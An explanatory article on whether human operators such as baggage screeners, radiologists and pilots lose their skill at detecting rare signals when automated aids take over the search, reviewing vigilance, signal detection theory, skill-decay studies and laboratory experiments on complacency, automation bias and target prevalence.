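# Loss of human monitoring skill when automation keeps watch

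## What watching for rare events demands, and how it can fail

Loss of monitoring skill under automation is a decline in a person's own ability to notice rare, important signals after a machine has taken over the search for them. Baggage screeners, radiologists, endoscopists, pilots and control-room operators learned to search for themselves, and many now work beside a system that also searches and alerts them. Researchers still dispute whether the ability fades, how fast, and whether people lose skill at spotting signals, effort, willingness to report doubtful cases, or the habit of looking at all.

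Airport screeners traditionally look at an X-ray image of every bag, and nearly every bag is harmless. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, notes that automated explosives detection already lets some hold bags through without a screener seeing the image. Cabin bags are following. Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection’s automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*, reported that an AI-based detector had won European approval for "alarm-only" screening, in which the officer looks at an image only when the software raises an alarm. By July 2026, the official list from ECAC (2026), the European Civil Aviation Conference, also included a second developer's system. A director at Smiths Detection promised, in Airport Industry-News' *Smiths Detection achieves certification for AI-driven baggage screening solution*, that officers could now focus their attention where it matters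 most. That may be so, but if the software went down after a year of alarm-only screening, the same officers would have to search every bag by eye again.

### The watch

In psychology, vigilance means sustaining attention over time to detect rare, unpredictable signals. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts how its study began during wartime, when British airborne radar observers were hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay. Although they were extensively trained and highly motivated, the observers missed more and more of the blips on their screens as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He built a "Clock Test", in which a pointer moved round in steps and occasionally jumped two steps. Observers watched for two hours and reported the double jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first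 half hour, then declined more slowly.

This fall within a single watch is the vigilance decrement. In many later tasks, it was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15. Observers who had to watch three displays at once declined from the first signal. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, cite a review of military, medical, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding work in which the decline began after 5 to 15 minutes.

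The decrement also goes away quickly, so it cannot be a loss of skill. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that Mackworth restored detection with a half-hour break, a telephone call, or feedback on performance. Urging people to pay attention had no effect.

The decrement also doesn't appear in every task. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts as they read the mammograms of more than a million women in the English screening programme. The experts kept finding the same share of cancers over as many as 200 women in a row. Their reading time fell from about 74 seconds per woman to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. The researchers point out that a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it,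 whereas a radar blip disappears, and that the experts chose their own pace and breaks. They also describe an airport study in which screeners who worked for up to an hour, with breaks when they wanted them, caught as many simulated threats as colleagues limited to 20 minutes. On that reasoning, a screener reading a still image should stay accurate for longer than an endoscopist, who may have a growth in view for only a moment.

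### A duller eye or a stricter one

The mammogram readers said "recall" less often as a session went on. They could have got worse at the task, got better at it, or just become more reluctant to say it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists took up in the 1950s, separates these possibilities.

The screener says yes or no to whether each bag holds a threat. A yes is a hit if the bag holds a threat and a false alarm if it doesn't. A no is a miss if the bag holds a threat and a correct rejection if it doesn't. The hit rate is the share of threats that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that get a yes. The rates of misses and correct rejections can be calculated from these two.

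Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) describe the model behind these measures in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Each image gives the observer some amount of evidence, such as how suspicious the bag looks. That amount varies even among harmless bags, so they form one bell curve, and the threats form another that lies further to the right and partly overlaps it. The observer says yes whenever the evidence passes a cut-off called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The measure c is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the peaks, and a positive c means the observer leans towards saying no.

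d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion to a position on the standard bell curve, so z of 50% is 0 and z of 84% is about 1. The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide, which cannot be confirmed from yes-or-no answers alone.

A screener might start with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and then the hit rate might fall to 64%. The table shows three possible false-alarm rates after that drop.

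| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| False alarms unchanged | 64% | 10% | 1.64 | 0.46 |
| False alarms fall too | 64% | 4% | 2.11 | 0.70 |
| One image in five ignored | 64% | 8% | 1.76 | 0.52 |

If false alarms stay at 10%, the screener has lost sensitivity, meaning that threats now look more like harmless bags. The value of c also rises, but only because the midpoint has moved; the cut-off has not moved relative to the harmless bags. If false alarms drop to 4%, the screener can still tell threats from harmless bags as well as before but is demanding more evidence. The hit rate and the number of missed threats are the same in both cases, so they can't distinguish one from the other. The overall percentage of correct answers is no better a guide. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people with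 the same d′ of 2.0 who score 84% and 74% on a memory test. Their scores differ because one of them says yes more freely.

The bottom row of the table is harder to interpret. Suppose the screener's perceptual skill and criterion are unchanged, but one image in five gets an automatic no without a proper look. Hits and false alarms both fall by a fifth, and the formulas give what looks like lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate warn that lapses of attention are hard to distinguish from that combination, so a fall in d′ does not by itself prove that a perceptual skill has been lost.

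Very low false-alarm rates cause similar trouble. Suppose a tester shows a screener 100 harmless bags before and after, and the screener raises no false alarms in either test. The z of zero is minus infinity, so the tester has to replace the zero, commonly with half an error in 100. Hit rates of 80% before and 64% after then give a d′ of 3.42 and 2.93. The screener may only have become stricter, but the change looks like lost sensitivity because the measured false-alarm rate was already zero and couldn't fall.

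Vigilance researchers have disagreed about the cause of the decrement since 1963, when one pair of experimenters blamed the criterion and another pair blamed sensitivity. A 1995 pooled analysis of 138 experimental conditions pointed to a real loss of sensitivity in most of them, but critics replied in 2016 that false-alarm rates near zero could have produced much of the apparent loss. Klein and Feltmate accept that artefact but don't rule out a loss of sensitivity, which seems right. For the mammogram readers, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues favour a criterion shift, because d′ held steady while the readers grew more reluctant to recall patients.

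A stricter criterion is not necessarily a fault, either. *The Watching* (Gawron, 2019) gives a formula for the best criterion, which rises with the ratio of harmless cases to real ones and falls as a miss becomes worse relative to a false alarm. If one bag in a hundred contains a threat and both errors are equally bad, the screener should say yes only when the evidence is 99 times likelier to come from a threat than from a harmless bag. At a d′ of 2.12, that policy would catch fewer than one threat in seven. Screeners should be less strict than this, because a missed bomb is far worse than a needless search. Still, people who see few targets have a reason to report fewer, and they can do so without having lost any skill.

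### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined how automation affects operators over months and years. She wrote mainly about chemical and power plants, with examples from the flight deck. Designers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, but they still leave that operator to watch that the automatic system is working and to take over when it is not. Both duties require abilities that the operator no longer gets to practise.

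Bainbridge's clearest case is manual control. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge of the plant fades in a similar way, because people easily recall only what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills.

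Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge called it "humanly impossible" to watch for unlikely abnormalities for long, so an alarm has to do it. Somebody must then notice when the alarm fails, but operators do not keep checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. Making them write down readings does not help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may require the most spending on operator training. She recommended that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, if that is not possible, practice on a simulator.

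The argument has lasted. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* credits Bainbridge with foreseeing problems that later led to accidents, and Sharpe and colleagues extend the worry to AI, which they think turns active detection into passive oversight. But few measurements support the argument, and its clearest example of a fading skill is the timing of control actions, which is a different ability from spotting a knife in an X-ray image. Bainbridge also remarked that manual operators may be poor at noticing changes in anything they do not look at as part of the job, so people probably missed some events before automation too.

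### Five causes of a missed signal

The screener could miss a knife for at least five reasons. The reason should affect how well they detect knives when someone switches the aid off and when unaided practice resumes.

Tiredness during a watch is unrelated to the aid itself. With or without the aid, misses should become more common late in a session and be rare in the first minutes after a rest. Switching off the software will not make a screener less tired, and weeks of practice will help no more than a break. Testers can avoid the problem by testing people when they are fresh.

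Complacency and bias exist only while the aid is running. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, and automation bias means following its wrong advice or missing what it fails to flag. Laboratory experiments have produced both. If they were the whole story, detection should return to its old level as soon as the screener knows that the aid is off, with no retraining. (Distrust can cause misses too. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, airport screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets when most of the alarms they got were false.)

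Sometimes the person has not been following the situation. Bainbridge observed that plant operators keep a current mental picture of the process, and that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build it. Someone who takes over from automation without that picture will do badly at first and recover within about the same time. Longer practice should add little. This matters a lot to a pilot or a driver but hardly at all to a baggage screener, who judges each bag separately.

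A lasting change in effort or criterion is harder to catch because it persists when the aid is off. Even when fresh, the screener still looks more briefly or needs more evidence before calling a search. If only the criterion has moved, hits and false alarms will both be lower and d′ will be about the same. If effort has dropped, viewing times should be shorter, and d′ may fall as in the bottom row of the table. In either case, a run of frequent targets with feedback, or a good reason to look longer, should restore detection quickly, perhaps within a session.

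Some evidence suggests that such habits carry over. The National Academies chapter cites several experiments in which people trained with frequent signals did better in later tests than people trained with rare ones, regardless of how often signals appeared in the test. Gawron describes a "vicious circle" that could keep a strict criterion in place, in which an observer who reports fewer signals comes to believe they are rarer and so reports even fewer. The mammogram readers are a partial counterexample, because their reluctance eased within hours. Their recall rate recovered partly after a 20-minute break and further after a night away.

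The remaining possibility is real loss of perceptual skill. In this case d′ stays low with the aid off, even when the screener is rested, trying hard and has unlimited time. It should also stay low when the test removes the effect of the criterion, for instance by showing two images side by side and asking which one holds the threat. Encouragement will not restore d′. Only practice on many real or realistic cases should, and the recovery should be gradual.

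A lower hit rate with the aid off is therefore evidence against complacency as the cause, since complacency needs a running aid, but researchers can't tell the other causes apart without also recording false alarms, the time since the last break and the speed of recovery. The best-known clinical result in this field, the fall in unaided detection among endoscopists who had worked with AI, counts the patients in whom the doctor found a growth and doesn't include false alarms.

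## How fast trained skills fade without practice

Bainbridge warned that abilities deteriorate without use but did not say how fast. The best available rates come from retention studies, in which a researcher teaches people a task, tests them, and tests them again after a period without practice. The time between the last practice and the new test is the retention interval, and the loss of skill over that time is skill decay. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, traces such studies back to the early twentieth century. Much of the interest has come from armed forces, which train large numbers of people and may call up reservists long after their training.

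### The average rate of loss

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles on how much skill people lose without practice. It measured the loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how far people's scores spread around the average. Straight after training the loss was 0.01 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. After more than a year without practice it was 1.4. If scores follow a bell curve, a trainee who was average at the end of the course would by then do worse than about 92% of the class had done at the end of it.

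People lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more when testers scored accuracy instead of speed. Arthur and colleagues count perceiving and decision making as cognitive, so skill at searching X-ray images seems likely to fade faster. But people lost less when they had to recognise something than when they had to recall it, and a screener looking at a bag is mostly recognising. It isn't obvious which effect would be bigger. Laboratories produced 88% of the data points, and people there usually learn an unfamiliar task from scratch and don't depend on it for their careers.

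*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) analyzed 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It treated time without practice as a continuous variable, which made it possible to estimate the rate of skill loss per month.

| What testers scored | Loss per month, in standard deviations | Time until half the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.08 | about 6.5 months |
| Speed | 0.06 | about 13 months |
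| A mixture of both | 0.06 | about 11 months |

The "gain" in the last column is the improvement from training. Suppose a course raises a class's average score from 60% to 80%, and the standard deviation of the scores is 20 points. The gain is then one standard deviation. If the class loses 0.08 standard deviations a month, or 1.6 points, its average falls to about 70% after six and a half months. It has lost half of the gain but still does better than people who never took the course. If the decline continued in a straight line, the average would return to 60% after a little over a year.

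Speed lasts twice as long as accuracy by this measure, although its monthly loss is only a quarter smaller. This is probably because training improves speed more than accuracy, so there is more speed to lose. Arthur and colleagues point out that accuracy reaches its maximum early in many tasks, while people keep getting faster.

At 0.08 standard deviations a month, accuracy would fall by just under one standard deviation in a year. Arthur and colleagues reported a larger drop, 1.4 standard deviations, for more than a year, but some of their studies ran well past twelve months, so the two analyses may not conflict.

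The bigger problem is that the newer analysis covers only procedural skills, which Tatel defines as learned actions with a non-verbal motor component, such as putting a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe. It excludes multiple-choice tests and any others that people can pass just by recognising the right answer. The motor part of a screener's decision is pressing a button, which is not the skill people worry about screeners losing. The most precise decay rates available therefore describe a different ability from noticing a knife, and applying them to vigilance work is a guess.

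### Mines, tanks and submarines

In *Decay in AN/PSS-14 Operator Skill at 30, 60, & 90 Days*, Hancock (2006) retested 52 young men who had spent a week learning to use a hand-held mine detector. The device sounds a tone over metal and adds a beep if its radar also picks up something in the ground. Trainees swept lanes that held dummy mines and scrap metal and marked each suspected mine. At the end of the course, the median trainee found every mine, but when trainees came across a piece of scrap, they also marked it as a mine almost 80% of the time.

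Hancock then retested separate groups after 30, 60 or 90 days. Detection had already fallen significantly at 30 days. Most of the loss came from poor technique with the metal detector, which worsened after one month and again after two. The trainees had particular trouble with small, low-metal mines so close to scrap that the two signals overlapped. They could presumably hear the tones as well as before, and the decline was at least partly in how they searched.

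In Afghanistan in 2003, an on-site assessment found that US Army operators who had not used their mine detectors for a month were finding only 73.6% of targets, and that most had deficient technique. Refresher training immediately afterwards raised the figure to 98.6%. This quick recovery suggests that the operators had stopped following the procedure properly but still had the underlying ability to tell a mine from scrap.

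Recognising vehicles is a more purely visual skill. In *Target Acquisition and Analysis Training System (TAATS)*, Heuckeroth, Smith and Shope (1988) taught soldiers at Fort Hood, Texas, to recognise 30 military vehicles over three days. The soldiers saw each vehicle from three angles, twice, while a recorded voice described its distinguishing features. In the test, they had to say whether the vehicle on each of 60 slides was a friend or a threat, and then name it. The day after training, the 48 soldiers in the main analysis named only 9.6 of the 60 correctly on average. Seventeen days later they named 5.4. The drop was about half a standard deviation, as much as Tatel and Ackerman's average rate would predict for six months.

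Friend-or-threat scores fell only from 40 correct slides to 36, but blind guessing would get about 30 right. The soldiers therefore lost around 40% of their advantage over guessing, nearly the same proportion as they lost in naming. This comparison is rough because some soldiers answered "don't know" instead of guessing.

The decline stopped after that early drop. Three weeks later the soldiers named slightly more vehicles, 6.9 slides' worth. Heuckeroth and colleagues traced the improvement to a National Guard exercise that had brought several of the vehicles to the base that July. The improvement was no longer significant when they excluded the vehicles present at Fort Hood, so simply seeing vehicles on the base had apparently worked as practice, without a lesson or test.

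These figures need some care because soldiers repeatedly failed to turn up. The Army supplied 180, but only 48 completed the three tests behind the main result, and just 14 took a fourth. Every slide also had a vehicle in the middle, so the tests did not measure detection, the skill of noticing that a vehicle has come into view, which Heuckeroth and colleagues list separately.

The result for sonar analysis is less clear. Wetzel, Konoske and Montague (1983), in *Estimating Skill Degradation for Aviation Antisubmarine Warfare Operators (AWs)*, tested 20 US Navy trainees at the end of a course and again after 25 days without doing any acoustic analysis. The trainees worked with lofargrams, charts of the frequencies in underwater sound, and had to analyse each one step by step before deciding what had made the sound. Their scores fell from 77% to 61% for systematic analysis and from 81% to 56%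 on calculation questions.

The trainees' average score for final classifications fell from 85% to 74%. The drop was not significant, but a test with 20 people and five charts could easily miss a real loss of perceptual skill. The charts also came from the school's small library, and trainees told the researchers afterwards that they had trouble with the analysis but remembered what the patterns looked like and recalled the answer. People who have memorised the test images can keep passing long after they lose the ability to judge new ones.

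### Perceptual learning that lasts

Laboratory studies of perception have found much better retention. Practice can make people better at telling similar sights or sounds apart, which psychologists call perceptual learning, and several teams have retested their volunteers months later. In *Feature-based attention enables robust, long-lasting location transfer in human perceptual learning*, all 18 observers returned after three to four months, and their improvement at judging the orientation of a pattern had persisted. *Increased Signal Complexity Improves the Breadth of Generalization in Auditory Perceptual Learning* describes seven listeners who still performed better after three or six months than they had before training.

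Some of the improvement fades over longer gaps. *Perceptual training yields rapid improvements in visually impaired youth* reports a modest but reliable decline after 12 months, with scores still far above the starting level. Only four participants took the 12-month test.

*Retention of Skilled Search after Nine Years* reports on people who had practised searching small groups of letters for any of six targets, and small groups of digits for the largest. After nine years without practice, they were only slightly slower overall, and the rate at which they searched through the items had not changed.

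There are reasons to doubt that this carries over to airports, where it would mean that a few months of alarm-only screening was no cause for concern. The searchers had at most four items to check, and the letters used as targets were always targets. A knife in a cabin bag can lie at any angle beneath a laptop, and new kinds of threat turn up. The military tasks also combined visual skill with things people had to remember, such as names, formulas or the right way to sweep the ground. One interpretation is that trained visual skill lasts rather well, while knowledge and routines for where to look fade within weeks. The evidence for this would be stronger if the sonar trainees had been tested on new charts.

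The evidence is thin for the cases that matter most here. None of these studies followed experienced X-ray screeners or radar operators through a long break, or had people wait for a rare signal. All three military studies tested beginners weeks after their first course and presented them with one target after another. The laboratory studies used simple patterns and only a few volunteers each.

### Overlearning and relearning

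The nine-year searchers may have kept their skill because they had practised it so much. Overlearning means continuing to practise after first reaching the required standard. If a person needs ten attempts to get a task right, another twenty is 200% overlearning. Gawron (2019), in *The Doing*, describes an experiment in which 80 students learned to balance on an unstable platform. After four weeks, those with 200% overlearning balanced better than those who had stopped at the standard. Arthur and colleagues suggest several reasons why overlearning helps, including that a well-practised task becomes more automatic and takes less concentration.

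Researchers disagree about whether overlearning slows forgetting or only raises the level from which people start to forget. A 1976 review of flying skills that Gawron cites supports the second view. It concluded that people who start with more skill still have more after a break, but that the amount they forget depends mainly on the length of the break. The vehicle study found a similar pattern. Soldiers who took the whole course twice named 15.4 slides correctly the next day and 10.3 about three weeks later. They lost about as many as soldiers who had taken it once, but still ended up well ahead. In a simulation of space missions, however, people who had practised 60 times lost twice as much as people who had practised 120 times. The benefit of extra practice also does not always last. In a tracking experiment with 465 students, those who had practised for eight hours were no better after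 two years than those who had practised for one.

A person who has lost a skill usually relearns it faster than they first learned it. Psychologists call the difference savings. If someone needed 20 attempts to learn a task and 8 to relearn it, the savings are 12 out of 20, or 60%. Gawron quotes a 1972 review that found people typically regained their old level in fewer than half the original number of attempts. So someone who scores poorly after a long break still has much of their training and needs a little practice to recover it.

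Quick relearning helps trainers but makes decay hard to measure, because a test is also practice. Suppose a person who used to score 85% makes ten attempts after a year without practice. The first four score 60%, 70%, 78% and 83%, and the other six score 85%. The average is about 80%, which looks like a loss of 5 points, but the loss on the first attempt was 25 points. In one tracking experiment that Gawron describes, people had made up their loss by the second or third attempt. Tatel and Ackerman therefore urge researchers to separate retention from relearning. The first attempt matters most when an automated aid has just failed, because the first bag a baggage screener checks may be the one with a knife in it.

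Repeated tests can hide how much a skill fades over months. In *Transfer of Training and Skill Retention*, Leonard, Wheaton and Cohen (1976) taught 106 US soldiers about hand grenades and gave them a practical test. One group took the test right after the lessons and again at 6 and 17 weeks, and showed no decline. Groups that first took the test after a delay generally did worse the longer they had waited.

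Tatel and Ackerman also point out that people can trade speed for accuracy. A returning screener who takes twice as long over each bag may catch as many threats as before. A test that counts only hits would then show no loss of skill, even though the checkpoint queue would move more slowly.

### How much practice is enough

People relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, an effect called savings, so a short refresher session should restore most of what they have lost. In the grenade study, six weeks after the lessons, soldiers who had repeated them were better at choosing and maintaining grenades than soldiers who had not, but no better at arming them or taking up the right throwing position. After 17 weeks, the refresher helped with throwing positions too. A refresher can only restore what people have already lost, so its benefit should grow as they lose more.

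Operators in the automated plants that worried Bainbridge also need refreshers. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) ran three studies with a total of 240 people, using a simulated process control task. They compared practising the task again, being tested on it, and symbolic rehearsal, in which people go through the task without operating the plant. Earlier experiments on starting up a simulated plant had found that practice and a demonstration of the skill both helped people retain it, although the demonstration took more mental effort.

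Field evidence is scarcer. *What should I do now?* describes a chemical industry trial in which 24 trainee technicians rehearsed emergencies in virtual reality. They made fewer errors and responded faster. The results are promising, but they concern what to do in an emergency. None of these refreshers trained people to detect that something has gone wrong, which, as Gawron notes, the operator has to do first.

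*Training peripheral vision to read* offers the best hint about how much practice is needed to maintain a perceptual skill. Volunteers with normal sight learned to read with the edge of their visual field, a skill they had no use for outside the laboratory. One group kept much but not all of the improvement after three months without practice. Five people from another group came back for a session each month and kept nearly all of theirs. The two groups had trained differently, so the comparison isn't clean, but if monthly sessions can preserve a skill like this, maintaining a perceptual skill may take fairly little practice.

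### Practising beside an aid

Retention studies measure how skills fade when people stop using them entirely. Arthur and colleagues even excluded experiments in which people had rehearsed the task in their heads. Hardly anyone who works with an automated aid stops practicing completely. An endoscopist with AI still steers the instrument and watches the screen all day, and a radiologist still reads the scan. Tatel and Ackerman list occasional opportunities to perform among the factors that may change the rate of decay, and the soldiers at Fort Hood seem to have benefited from just having the vehicles nearby. On this evidence, people who work with an aid should lose their skill more slowly than people who stop altogether.

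Some practice slows the loss of skill but does not always prevent it. Gawron cites a 1967 study in which military pilots who flew only to stay proficient had more deficiencies than pilots with regular flying duties, and those who had done so for two years or more had the most. It also matters which part of the job people practise. When software draws a box around a suspicious spot, the doctor practises judging the spot but not finding it. Under alarm-only screening, officers see only the images that the software flags, so they get no practice at finding a knife it missed. They could therefore work regularly and still hardly use the skill they would need if the software failed.

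Experience, by contrast, should slow the decline. A screener with ten years on the job has overlearned the search far more than the beginners in these experiments, so their rates probably exaggerate how quickly that screener's skill would fade. The rates may be more realistic for a recruit who has always had an aid and never got that much practice. Finding the rate for a particular workplace requires testing its staff with the aid switched off.

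Working beside an aid could also be worse for a screener's skill than not working at all. A screener who spends a year with a reliable detector may learn to glance at the image and wait for the alarm, and will keep doing so when the alarm is off. A screener who spends that year away doesn't practise searching either, but doesn't learn a habit that replaces it. The returning screener also knows that a year has passed and can ask for a refresher, while the one who worked every day has little reason to think of it.

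## Laboratory experiments on people monitoring alongside automation

People who work beside a steady automated aid can start to miss its failures within about 20 minutes, far too soon for a trained skill to have faded. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a simple PC flight simulation. Participants steered to keep a marker on target and managed the fuel, both by hand, while an automated routine monitored the engines for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

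For some participants, the automated routine caught a constant percentage of malfunctions, either low or high, throughout four half-hour sessions. For the others, the percentage alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were catching far fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people with the alternating one. The group reported figures for the constant routine in a set of US Navy papers, Morrison's *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (1993). People caught more than 75% of malfunctions when they watched the engines themselves, but only about 32% of those the routine missed.

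The alternating aid failed more often than the consistently good one and less often than the consistently poor one, so the number of failures can't easily explain why its users did better. More likely, they never settled on an opinion of the aid and so kept checking it.

In the Navy papers, eight pilots did better than the 12 non-pilots but showed the same kind of decline with automation. The pilots caught about 70% of malfunctions when monitoring by hand and about 55% of those the automation missed.

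It is debatable whether all of this is complacency. A person with three tasks has to neglect something, and it is reasonable to neglect an automated routine that catches most malfunctions. To prove complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often people should have checked the automation and show that they checked it less than that. In an experiment by Avril, Cegarra and colleagues, participants again had three tasks, one of them automated, this time for 90 minutes. When the automation was perfectly reliable, people looked at it less and less, and when it failed every time, they looked at it more and more. They looked at it less the more they trusted it. Looking less at automation that never fails is not a mistake, although it would become one if the automation failed.

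Automation bias is easier to establish because it produces wrong answers. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a very reliable but imperfect computer aid and gave others none. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task. Those with the aid missed events when it failed to prompt them, and they followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted their training and other instruments they knew to be accurate.

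### A single failure

The automation in the 1993 experiment failed several times an hour, but real autopilots and alarms may run for months without a fault, and people may treat them differently. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) addressed this in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, which used the same kind of simulation but had the automation miss only one malfunction. People who also had the other tasks to do were still poor at catching it, and fewer caught it in the last ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the first ten.

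Giving each person only one failure is more realistic but produces very little data. Each participant either catches it or doesn't, so researchers can't calculate individual detection rates and must compare groups. If fewer people catch a failure late in the session, the cause could be growing trust in the automation or just the usual vigilance decrement. But the experiment rules out the idea that people miss automation failures only when there are a lot of them. If anything, a long run without a failure gives people more reason to stop looking.

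### Giving the task back

If people miss failures because they have stopped checking, making them do the job themselves for a while should help. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, over three half-hour sessions divided into nine ten-minute blocks. In the fifth block, one group did the engine task by hand. In a second group, only participants who had been catching too few failures did so. A control group left the task to the automation throughout.

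The Navy papers include an early version with 18 non-pilots. In the first 40 minutes, all three groups caught only about 35% of failures. After the manual block, the two groups that could take over averaged about 62%, even though the automation was running again. A companion paper in the collection Morrison edited gives about 60% for the first block after the change, against roughly 30% for the control group. The advantage shrank over the following blocks. In another experiment, people took over twice, in the fifth and eighth blocks, and their detection stayed above its original level through the twelfth. Parasuraman and his co-authors thought this might work indefinitely, but two hours of data is weak support for that.

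People's performance during the manual block may be more relevant to lost skill. They had missed most failures for 40 minutes, but did much better as soon as they did the task themselves. They could evidently still recognise a malfunction but had not been looking for one, or not often enough.

It is less clear why the improvement lasted after the automation came back. Ten minutes of handling malfunctions could have reminded people what a malfunction looks like or how common malfunctions are, or got them back into the habit of glancing at the engines. A researcher could test these explanations by having another group watch the same ten minutes of malfunctions without handling them. Whatever the reason, the result supports Bainbridge's advice that operators should take manual control for a short time in every shift, although she hoped this would preserve their skill, and here it improved participants'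 attention within minutes.

In a further experiment in the Navy papers, participants could hand over the steering task for two minutes at a time, and did so between 3 and 10 times in a 20-minute session. In the preliminary results, performance got worse as the number of switches rose. It fell less when people decided for themselves when to switch than when the computer decided. Avril and colleagues used planned takeovers, which greatly reduced the drift in where people looked.

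### When targets become rare

An aid can also affect detection by changing how often people encounter a target. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in a hundred did. The displays were no harder when tools were rare, but people had become used to answering no and did so sooner.

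Wolfe and colleagues then used simulated baggage X-rays to investigate the extra misses. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), they attributed the misses to a stricter criterion for reporting a target, not to a loss of sensitivity. Several attempts to make people less strict failed, but a short burst of searches with frequent targets and full feedback worked. People then kept a better criterion while targets were rare and feedback was absent.

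*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) provides the clearest evidence on how fast the prevalence effect reverses. Wolfe and Van Wert raised and lowered the share of bags with a target in a smooth wave over 1,000 bags. People's criterion followed these changes, while d′ stayed about the same. People answered no fastest when targets were rare. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that rarity affects both the evidence a person needs before calling an object a target and the point at which the person gives up searching. Both shifted in both directions within a single experiment, which makes the prevalence effect look very unlike the slow loss of a skill.

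Part of the shift is sensible according to Gawron's formula, but people don't seem to account on their own for how much worse it is to miss a bomb than to raise a false alarm.

An automated aid can make targets rare for its user even if the number of threats stays the same. Suppose 1,000 bags contain 20 threats, and a detector flags 80% of the threats and 5% of the harmless bags.

| | Bags | Threats | Share with a threat |
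|---|---|---|---|
| All bags | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Bags with an alarm | 65 | 16 | 25% |
| Bags without an alarm | 935 | 4 | 0.4% |

An officer who looks at every image now sees two groups of bags. One alarmed bag in four holds a threat, so the officer has good reason to take alarms seriously. Among the other bags, threats are about five times rarer than before. Wolfe's results suggest that the officer will search those bags more briefly and miss a larger share of the threats that the detector failed to flag.

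The officer and detector together may still do better than the officer alone. An unaided officer who missed 30% of the 20 threats would let six through. With the detector, an officer who accepted every correct alarm could miss half of the four threats it didn't mark and let only two through. The checkpoint can therefore be safer even if the officer's hit rate on unmarked bags falls, but only while the detector is working.

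Alarm-only screening should have the opposite effect on the criterion, making officers more willing to call a search because threats are common among the alarmed bags. If the software failed, they would probably call too many searches at first, then fewer as they saw more harmless bags. No experiment seems to have tested this, but Wolfe and Van Wert's results imply that the adjustment would take hundreds of bags at most.

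### Expecting help with the search

Breast screening is a good place to test whether people search less carefully because they know that help is coming. In one common arrangement, the reader searches a mammogram alone, and then computer-aided detection (CADe) marks suspicious areas for a second look. The first search is supposed to be as thorough as it would be without the computer. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) asked whether it is in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*. The group published the full journal version in 2020.

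In one experiment, 52 people with no medical training searched 100 artificial images that resembled mammograms for small clusters of specks. Each person did this once with a computer's marks appearing after a first search and once without marks. Eye tracking showed that people covered less of the image in the first search when they knew that marks would follow. With the computer's help, they found many more of the targets it marked and did about as well on the unmarked ones as they had without it.

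Expecting help changed where people looked but did not measurably increase the number of targets they missed. Perhaps they skipped only the areas least likely to contain a target, or perhaps the second look made up for the less thorough first one. Du-Crow and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion: a study will overstate the benefit of CADe if it compares a reader's answers before and after the marks appear and the "before" search is weaker than a normal one.

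*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports experiments with rare targets. Participants missed fewer cancers overall when they searched first and saw the marks afterwards than when the marks were there from the start, with no increase in false alarms. This doesn't contradict the worry about a safety net, because the experiments compared two ways of using an aid, while Du-Crow and colleagues compared having an aid with having none. Participants who knew that marks would follow could have searched a little less thoroughly at first and still done much better than with marks on the screen from the beginning. Of the cancers that the computer correctly marked, however, participants missed 11% when they searched first and only 6% when they saw the marks immediately, presumably because some had already decided that the image was clear and didn't change their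 minds.

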